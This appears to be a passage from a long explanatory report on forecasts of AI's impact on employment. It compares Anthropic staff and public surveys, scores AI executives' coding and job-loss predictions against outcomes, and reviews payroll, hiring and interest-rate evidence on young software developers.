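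The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI capability are therefore a poor guide to what its members would say about jobs. Even if economists agreed completely with the panel about AI, their job forecasts could still differ by millions of workers.

### What Anthropic's staff expect of their own jobs

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

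The two groups do different work, so both could be right about their own jobs. A programmer at an AI company does many tasks that AI already handles well, while a nurse or an electrician does few. Among adults who already use AI at work, 26% said it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of staff. METR's trial showed that people can misjudge such savings badly.

*The AI expectations gap* also reports that, among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar in strength in the two groups. The staff differ from the public mainly in how much they expect AI to be able to do, and do not seem more optimistic about how automation affects employment. If the link between automation and unemployment holds equally in both groups, the staff should on average expect more unemployment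 than the public.

This finding compares Anthropic's staff with the public, whereas Karger and colleagues analysed disagreement among economists. Economists could disagree mostly about AI's effects while staff and the public disagree mostly about its abilities.

A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed held similar views of what AI can do now. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, measured in hours, while employed adults expected 28%. When Anthropic's researchers put the answers into the company's own economic model, the median staff member's answers implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%.

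A model derived those growth figures from people's opinions about their own work, so it would be a mistake to quote 17.1% as what Anthropic's staff believe. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast for growth around 2030 was 2.4% a year. The people surveyed were different, but a gap this large suggests that the model derives much more growth from such opinions than the public would.

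The staff own shares in the company and chose to work there, so their high expectations of AI are unsurprising. Self-interest explains their views on unemployment less well. Those who expected the most automation tended to expect more unemployment, although an employee who wanted to feel good about the company could have said that AI would do most of their work and that everyone would find something better to do.

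### Why some experts are calmer

Walsh's experts rated AI's abilities lower than the public did, as you'd expect if they worried less about job losses because they knew what AI can't do. Pew's experts rated its abilities higher than the public did. In 2024, 51% of them thought AI would be better than professional drivers at driving people around, compared with 19% of the public. The figures were 42% and 19% for customer service, and 41% and 26% for medical diagnosis. Knowledge of AI's technical limits therefore can't be the main reason Pew's experts worried less about jobs in general.

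They might instead have known how slowly employers adopt new technology, or how often new jobs replace old ones. But economists study these questions, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in them. The AI experts in the economists' study expected larger losses from rapid progress than the economists did.

Another possible reason is that the experts are in comfortable positions. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them, compared with 24% of the public. People who feel safe may find it easier to believe that others will be safe too. But 40% of the experts were students, who have less security than established researchers. Experts under 30 were about as likely as those aged 45 or over to think AI would be good for the country (57% and 54%), and somewhat more likely to expect to benefit themselves. This is only moderate evidence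 against the explanation, because students of AI may be counting on high salaries later. Walsh's readers also fit the explanation poorly, since 40% of them reported incomes of at least $100,000, yet they put more occupations at risk than the experts did.

Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country, so something besides expertise and income matters. This 27-point gap is more than three times the gap between company and university experts. Men made up 74% of the sample, which raised the overall share to 56%. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

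The experts may also have been reluctant to think that their own work does harm. Only 25% of them were very or extremely concerned about AI causing job loss, compared with 56% of the public, even though they expected losses in many occupations. Reluctance could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that new jobs will appear. Reluctance also does not easily explain the more recent surveys, in which AI experts forecast more damage than economists did, and Anthropic's staff connected automation with unemployment as readily as anyone else. Those who feel the most guilt may have left the field or joined a company that promises to reduce the harm.

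Pew could partly test these explanations with data it already has, by reporting company and university experts' answers to the job questions separately. If the two groups have similar technical knowledge but the company experts are calmer about job loss, money or loyalty becomes a more likely reason. Testing the effect of job security would require surveying people with safe, well-paid jobs outside AI, such as judges and senior doctors. If they are as calm as AI experts, job security alone may be enough to explain the experts' calm.

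Experts' reluctance to predict job losses from their own technology is harder to isolate. Researchers could ask robotics specialists about jobs lost to chatbots, and language-model specialists about jobs lost to robots. If each group expected the other's technology to eliminate more jobs, the reason could be reluctance or better knowledge of their own technology's limits. The survey would therefore have to ask separately what each technology will be able to do and how many jobs it will eliminate. Reluctant experts would rate their own technology's abilities as highly as outsiders do but expect it to eliminate fewer jobs. Researchers could then check each group's employment forecasts for the next year or two against the outcomes to see which group knew more.

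## Chief executives' forecasts of coding automation and job loss

The heads of AI companies mostly make their forecasts in interviews and at conferences. Nobody asks them all the same question or pays them for accuracy, and some have more money at stake than almost any survey respondent. Several have named dates, though, some of which have passed.

### Forecasts and deadlines

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast on 10 March 2025, in an interview transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive as long as it couldn't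 do such things, but thought it would eventually do those too.

In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to a paraphrase in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). When an interviewer in Davos asked in January 2026 whether the job losses would take longer, he stood by the timescale, saying "I would stick with that," according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In the same conversation, he said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from AI doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish.

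Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away", but gave no date. He added that people had always been good at finding new things to do (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that for white-collar work done at a computer, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months (The Decoder, *Microsoft AI CEO*).

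Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has repeatedly disputed such warnings. In June 2025 he expected some jobs to become obsolete but said that companies hire more people when they become more productive (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). A month later he ruled out mass job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs*).

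By spring 2026 Huang was calling the claim about half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous". He argued that coding is only one task in a software engineer's job, whose purpose is to solve problems, and that the world could use a trillion lines of code where people now imagine needing a billion (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). He gave no evidence that customers would pay for that much software.

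| Forecast | Falls due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Wrong for the industry and for Anthropic as a whole, right for some teams |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Right for some engineers, wrong for the industry |
| Amodei: AI does most or all software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Undecided |
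| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | No sign of it at the early end |
| Suleyman: AI fully automates most desk tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman: many jobs will go | No date | Altman says he expected more by now |
| Huang: no mass job losses | No date | Right so far |

The forecast about software engineering has a month left, and whether it is judged correct may depend on which evidence is used. If the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October were accurate, AI would already be doing most of the work they used to do. But METR understood that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training a model. In August, Anthropic was offering senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).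 These offers suggest that AI could not yet do the whole job.

### Whose code, and what counts as writing it

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant in March 2025. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code that anyone produces. Others have since applied the forecast only to Anthropic, which is kinder to him. The shares vary enormously with the code counted. Most of these figures come from Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, and the one for merged code comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*:

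| Code counted | Date of figure | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code by Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | January 2026 | 100% |
| The Claude Code program itself | January 2026 | About 90% |
| All code at Anthropic, according to a spokesperson | January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About October 2025 | About 50% |
| Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% |
| American Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site | January 2026 | About 29% |

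Cherny also said that "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic came from AI, but a company spokesperson contradicted this. The spokesperson's range leaves it unclear whether Anthropic had reached 90% four months after the deadline.

Amodei had declared success earlier, telling Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in autumn 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Drawing on public remarks and conversations with employees, Redwood Research roughly estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company's average was nearer 50%.

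Redwood was counting merged code, meaning code that a company accepts into a shared project. Programmers also write short scripts to run once and throw away, and AI produces these in large quantities. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, 500 of them by AI, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (4,500 lines out of 5,000). Redwood thought that AI's share of Anthropic's code would be closer to 90% if such scripts were included.

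"Written by AI" is also vague. Cherny said he didn't make even small edits by hand, whereas Amodei, speaking at Davos, described engineers who edit what the model produces. A company has to decide who wrote a line that AI drafted and an engineer corrected. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel made a more basic objection. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, already write all the code that computers run, yet programmers still have jobs.

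AI can also write a large share of the code while increasing useful output only slightly. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a week might still write 100, while AI adds 900 lines for charts and tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI's share is then 90%, but the benefit depends on how useful those 900 lines are. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. One reader expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that good engineers check everything they merge.

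Amodei told Patel early in 2026 that AI writing 90% of lines of code was "a very weak criterion". He described harder ones, in which AI writes all the lines, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks, then all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers could move to higher-level work. He thought demand for software engineers would later fall by 90%, but did not say when. He complained that people had confused AI writing 90% of lines with this 90% fall in demand.

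He was still wrong on any ordinary reading of the March forecast, by a wide margin for the industry and by at least a few months for Anthropic. One such error doesn't prove much about his judgement. Redwood interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, and someone who makes many forecasts with that confidence should expect about a third to be wrong. Redwood was more troubled that he later presented the forecast as having come true.

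### The retreat of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 Amodei spoke in New York alongside Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this tenth expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats this as a change from his earlier warnings. Three weeks later Altman told an interviewer that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted" that it hadn't.

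Only Altman had admitted to a mistake, although Rogelberg's article presents both men as doing so. Reporters had also exaggerated some of the original forecasts, so in 2026 the executives seemed to retreat from some claims they had never made. Rogelberg leaves "entry-level" out of Amodei's forecast, so that it covers half of all white-collar jobs, and Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'* extends it to all of them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that in 2025 AI would probably work like a mid-level engineer, which Axios reported as a claim that companies would soon not need mid-level coders.

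**New labour data** is the explanation Altman gave, and it fits him fairly well. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI, in data up to March 2026. In a survey of thousands of executives, nearly 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes both findings. Someone who had expected visible job losses by 2026 should have been less worried after seeing these results.

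Altman also gave a more personal reason. He had let AI answer his emails and messages, but went back to writing them himself because he cared about dealing with people. His experience is weak evidence about the labour market, since few junior office workers have jobs like his.

The data fits Amodei's forecast less well. At Davos in January, his interviewer told him that economists could find no discernible effect of AI on jobs. He agreed that there had been none when he made the forecast, but thought he could now see the beginnings of one in coding. He kept his range of one to five years. His forecast runs to 2030, so it implies little about the first twelve months, and one year without a clear effect on jobs is not much reason to change it.

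Investors and the public gave both Altman and Amodei a reason to sound more cheerful. Their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at estimated valuations of around $1 trillion each. Altman mentioned people who had accused him of fearmongering. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and facing regulators, so alarming the public had become riskier. Amodei was also addressing the financial industry, which employs many of the junior analysts he had said were at risk.

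Suleyman also softened his forecast, in June, although Microsoft had been a public company for decades and had no share listing to prepare for. AIChief quotes him as saying that "tasks" in his February remark "does not mean jobs", which is consistent with his original words. But Tech.co reports that he now expected AI to help workers complete their tasks, a much weaker claim than his earlier forecast that AI would fully automate most of them. A coming share sale therefore can't be the whole reason that executives softened their forecasts that spring, although public hostility could have affected all three.

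**A change of emphasis** best explains Amodei's statements. In May 2026 he said much the same as in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would make programmers more productive until it could do the rest of their work too. The two predictions are compatible. Suppose AI does a share *a* of a job, the remaining work takes people as long as before, and customers buy *d* times as much of the product. Employers then need *d* × (1 − *a*) times as many workers.

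When AI does 90% of the work, employers need as many workers as before only if customers buy ten times as much. If customers buy four times as much, employers need 40% as many workers. At 99% automation, sales would have to grow a hundredfold to save every job, and at 100% no increase in sales would save any. Someone who accepts this arithmetic can truthfully give one audience a reassuring forecast for next year and another audience an alarming one for 2030.

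On 5 May he also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg points out that workers need time to retrain and companies need time to find new customers, so rapid automation could put people out of work even if demand eventually caught up. Altman also said that the risk he had warned of might still arrive. In February he had expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

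### What followed

Amodei's reassuring tone lasted about a month. In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In September, two months before Anthropic sold its shares, he urged the whole industry to slow down. If he had softened his message in May to please investors, he stopped doing so months before the sale. But he called for the slowdown because of fast AI progress and its dangers, so the call doesn't show whether his forecast about jobs had changed.

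In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay that was much less alarming than Amodei's warnings. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. American unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list. McCrory noted that employers were hiring fewer young people in the most exposed jobs, but he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

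Lichtenberg reads these findings as undermining the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast. They are evidence against a crisis in 2026, the earliest date in his range of "one to five years", but everything McCrory found is compatible with a crisis in 2029. McCrory also conceded that the outlook would be different if AI began to automate innovation itself, which is the development Amodei has in mind.

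Both men work for Anthropic and presumably own shares in it. If their interest in its share price determined what they say about jobs, we would expect them to say similar things. A cynic could reply that the company benefits from having both messages, one to impress investors and the other to calm the public, but no statement by either man could count against that theory.

### The money at stake

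Anthropic employees' holdings were worth about $232 billion at the $83 share price when the company listed on 19 November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, calculates that this averages roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

Figures from Anthropic's securities filing, reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), roughly add up to the total. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, each of which lets them buy a share for an average of $2.91. At a share price of $83, each option was worth about $80, and all of them together about $144 billion. Another 1.1 billion shares in other awards were worth about $91 billion. The sum is about $235 billion, which differs slightly from the total because of rounding.

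The average is much higher than a typical employee's holding because early employees own far more. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, while Fore says at least 400 hold more than $100 million. If about half the staff are above $10 million, the median holding is close to $10 million. Amodei and his six co-founders each own about $20 billion of shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which reduces their personal gain, but they still want the money for the causes they support.

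Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. A 10% rise or fall from the listing price would change the average holding by about $4.5 million, more than ten years' base salary for the senior engineers Anthropic was recruiting in August.

Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money will attract people who don't share Anthropic's aims. The company began asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy. The question is a poor filter because anyone who wants the job can guess which answer the company prefers.

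### Whether the warnings are advertising

David Stout, who runs webAI, argues that founders predict mass job losses because they have to justify enormous investment in AI. An AI company that sells tools to office workers can earn part of what employers spend on software, but one that replaces those workers can earn part of the far larger amount employers spend on wages. Axios observed that Amodei gave his warning about jobs after spending the day on stage promoting Claude's coding ability.

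Huang made a different accusation, that Amodei describes AI as frightening to argue that Anthropic "should be the only company building it". An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever claimed this and said he wanted a transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. Huang has his own interest in the dispute, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone building AI and benefits when more companies build it. Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, and at Davos compared the trade to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

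Amodei has suggested a tax that would cost Anthropic money, and his defenders can cite this as evidence that his warnings are not self-serving. He told Axios that AI companies should perhaps pay around 3% of their revenue to the government to redistribute, and said this was "not in my economic interest". Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so the tax would have cost it about $300 million a year. But he loses nothing by suggesting a tax that no government has adopted. It would also apply to his competitors, and customers might end up paying some of it.

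Public hostility is a more immediate drawback of such warnings. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed at Davos that there was a risk of a popular backlash over jobs and thought people's fears were reasonable. Axios also reported that other leading AI executives shared Amodei's concern in private and that chief executives were afraid to talk about it. If warnings were good advertising, those AI executives would have had a reason to make them publicly. But Axios doesn't name them, so readers can't check how many there were or what they said.

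A company's spending is another clue to what its chief executive believes. Amodei told Patel he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. Amodei replied that a small error could bankrupt the company. Revenue of $10 billion would reach $1 trillion after two years if it grew tenfold a year, but only $250 billion if it grew fivefold. In the second case, a company that had committed to spending $1 trillion a year would be $750 billion short.

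Patel suggested that Amodei's cautious spending would suit someone who expected slower progress. It would also suit someone who gave the faster outcome an even chance, because few people would risk their company on those odds. Amodei was also less sure how soon customers would pay for such AI than when it would exist. His spending is therefore consistent with his public statements, but it shows that he treats his dates as much less certain than the headlines suggest.

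### A motive that fits both forecasts

Critics have said that chief executives warn of job loss to impress investors, and that they offer reassurance about jobs to calm investors before a share sale. Either explanation could be true of a particular remark, but a motive is evidence about a forecast only if it makes an executive more likely to give that forecast than the alternative.

If executives with shares were as likely to warn about jobs as to reassure people, because both can be profitable, and independent experts were also evenly divided, an executive's warning would be no evidence of whether the shares influenced it. Someone without shares would be just as likely to give the same warning. If 80% of executives with shares gave warnings and only 40% of comparable experts without shares did, a warning would double the odds that the speaker held shares. Nobody has measured those percentages.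 Huang, Altman, Amodei and McCrory all have a stake in AI, but their statements vary.

A critic could test the accusation that these forecasts are advertising by predicting which executives will change their message and when. The critic could then collect every public remark an executive has made about jobs, noting the date and audience. If the remarks were consistently gloomier to investors than to voters, whatever the latest employment figures, advertising would be a good explanation. The few famous quotations are too small a sample for this test, and reporters chose them because they were striking.

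Chief executives have a clearer interest in forecasting early dates for coding automation than for job loss, since claims about lines of code frighten few people. Amodei's 90% forecast was too early, as that interest would lead one to expect. But he did not always choose the most flattering number. Early in 2026 he told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months before. The formula that follows from Cotra's argument gives roughly this effect on progress for the 2x uplift that heavy users had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. If he had only wanted to impress people, he could have quoted the 2x figure. The final deadline for his forecast that AI will do most or all of a software engineer's work is January 2027.

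## What has happened to software developers' jobs

If AI is going to put people out of work, software development is a likely place for it to start. AI is better at coding than at most office work, developers adopted it quickly, and few regulations restrict its use. American figures since 2022 show little sign of mass layoffs among developers, but they do show employers hiring fewer beginners, which is also displacement if AI is the reason.

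### Slower growth and fewer beginners

The number of Americans who write code for a living has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but much more slowly than before. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses a government household survey to track the occupations that involve the most programming, which employ about 3.7% of American workers. The Decoder reports that the rate of employment growth in these occupations has nearly halved.

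Crane and Soto also checked whether coders happened to work in industries that were slowing down. That did not explain the change, so something seems to have affected coders in particular. It could be AI, or a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. The tax change made developers more expensive to employ in every industry, so a check for slowing industries might not detect its effect.

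Employment has fallen most among the youngest developers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that by September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had grown. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed a large decline for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone older.

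Figures on hiring show a similar split. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026) cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that entry-level hiring had fallen by 65% since 2019 at big technology companies and by 75% at young startups. Engineers' share of all hiring rose from 46% to 55%, but the number of engineers hired would still have fallen if total hiring fell by more than about 16%. The decline in entry-level hiring is measured from three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it.

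Job advertisements have changed less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. But not every advertisement results in a hire, and AI may have led employers to advertise more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

### The Stanford payroll study

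The figures for young developers come from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows employers that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month.

The researchers score each occupation's exposure, meaning how susceptible its tasks are to automation by language models, and sort the occupations into fifths by score. Software developers, accountants and receptionists are in the most exposed fifth, and health aides are in the least exposed.

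Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

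The first version of the study became known for a different number, a 13% relative decline. This estimate compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same companies, so a company that cut all its hiring equally would not affect the result. The estimate rose to 16% in the November 2025 version. Quoting 13%, 16% and 19% as a single series exaggerates the change, because the gap on the simpler measure was already 15% in July 2025.

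In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the new version and say that the within-company estimates still point the same way but now depend more on choices in the analysis.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

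Anthropic's data on how people use Claude provides the best evidence that AI is involved. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, such as reformatting a document. Their employment showed no such pattern in occupations where users tend to use Claude to learn something or check their own work. The link with handing over tasks weakened with workers' age, which a general downturn would not obviously produce.

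### Interest rates and other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates discourage companies from spending on things that pay off years later, such as training beginners. A 2026 Brookings review of the research describes a study by two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that advertisements for AI-exposed jobs had begun to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argued that the rise in interest rates fits the timing of this decline better than AI does.

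Google sells AI and benefits if people blame something else for lost jobs. But other researchers also found that the decline began early, which is evidence against AI as the cause. In 2023 AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a well-known software engineering test, compared with 71.7% a year later. An employer that stopped hiring junior developers at the start of 2023 could hardly have been replacing them with AI, though it might have been acting on a forecast.

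Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. The gap between young workers also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to software companies in 2022.

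They also acknowledge that the decline in the within-company comparison becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they think the earlier decline was at least partly due to other causes.

In the August version they tested several explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, again for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
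|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, and the last figure is small enough to be due to chance. How to interpret this depends on why graduates' jobs have suffered. If the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if language models are particularly good at what universities teach, it removes part of AI's effect.

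Some of the decline also reverses a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, which leaves 17 to explain.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, blames a labour market in which employers are doing little hiring or firing (Fortune, 2026). Such a market would be hardest on new graduates, who tend to enter AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

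When the Stanford researchers leave out computer occupations, the gap hardly changes. This is good evidence that the wider pattern isn't just a slump in technology jobs, but it can't show why young developers have done badly, because it excludes them from the data. Besides AI, the possible causes for developers include interest rates, the tax change and excessive hiring during the pandemic. The researchers themselves attribute the fall in young developers' employment to "various factors".

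### Why the national totals hardly move

The Stanford study seems to contradict the Yale Budget Lab, which found no clear effect of AI on the national mix of occupations. The lab's researchers argue in an article for Brookings that if AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the most exposed occupations should shrink.

Both results can be right, because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57% of workers that age were in the two most exposed fifths. If employment among those exposed young workers falls by 11%, total employment falls by about 0.46% (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11). A change of that size would be hard to see in national totals even if AI had caused all of it.

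The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap, because it contains too many large companies and beginners may have found work at startups outside it. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national census survey, a difference that could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. Those industries employ many developers, so the disagreement matters less for developers than for the economy as a whole.

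In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated how many white-collar jobs there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. They estimated 33.4 million, but there are 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown quote the researchers' conclusion that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

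The shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If expected growth in white-collar jobs since 2019 were about two-thirds of a percentage point lower each year, there would be no shortfall. The actual fall of about 700,000 jobs since April 2023 is a firmer figure. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The report's subtitle, as listed by the Burning Glass Institute, is worded less cautiously and begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

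Beginners who miss out on such careers may still find work, but for less money. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job, and that their earnings were down 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The Stanford researchers found little change in base pay within occupations. Both findings can be true, because developers' salaries can hold steady while would-be developers take worse-paid jobs elsewhere.

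### When cheaper software needs more developers

Suppose an app takes ten days of developers' time and costs $10,000. At that price 100 customers a year order one, which provides 1,000 days of work. AI then cuts the job to five days, and competition cuts the price to $5,000. The effect on developers depends on how many customers want an app at the new price:

| Orders per year | Customers' total spending | Days of work |
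|---|---|---|
| 150 | $750,000 | 750 |
| 200 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| 300 | $1.5 million | 1,500 |

In this example, developers gain work only if customers spend more on apps in total than before. Economists call demand elastic when a lower price increases total spending. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has been elastic. Better tools made software cheaper and led to new products, and the number of developers grew.

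The jobs are harder to save if the price of an app falls by a smaller percentage than the labour needed to build it. If the AI costs $2,000 per app and the seller keeps an extra $1,000 as profit, the price falls only from $10,000 to $8,000. Orders still have to double to provide 1,000 days of work, but the smaller price cut gives customers much less reason to buy more.

Beginners can also lose work when developers as a whole do not. Suppose a senior developer works four of the original ten days and a beginner works six, and AI takes over five of the beginner's days. If orders double, senior developers' work rises from 400 days to 800 and beginners' work falls from 600 to 200, so the total is still 1,000 days. The American market since 2022 looks rather like this, although the tax change and interest rates could have produced a similar pattern.

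White-collar work more broadly seems to fit the first row of the table. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar sectors has fallen 1.9% since November 2022 while their output has kept growing. Customers are buying more, but not enough to offset the higher output per worker.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

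In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that better AI will not lead to mass layoffs of developers. They compare software work to a sandwich, with layers for deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a result that someone has to answer for. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they think more capable AI won't be enough by itself to automate the outer two. Since layoffs haven't followed even in software, where AI is furthest along, they expect most other professions to be better protected.

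There is good evidence that the outer layers have been harder to automate so far. Anthropic rates Claude much worse at choosing goals than at carrying out experiments, and companies that adopted coding agents spent longer reviewing code. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about any AI, and this evidence covers only today's.

Seldo, a blogger who works on evaluating AI, expects agents to take over much of delivery too. Agents are currently bad at reviewing code, fixing faults, releasing software and keeping it running, but Seldo sees "nothing structural" to stop them from learning. On one set of tests using real bugs, the best models' success rate rose from about 50% to 95% in two years. On harder tests it is about 59%. Much delivery work has a checkable result, and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work.

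Even Seldo thinks people may go on deciding what to build and what counts as good. Deciding what counts as good is close to Seldo's own job. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a stake, since they write a newsletter called *AI as Normal Technology* and their standing depends partly on whether AI turns out to be a normal technology.

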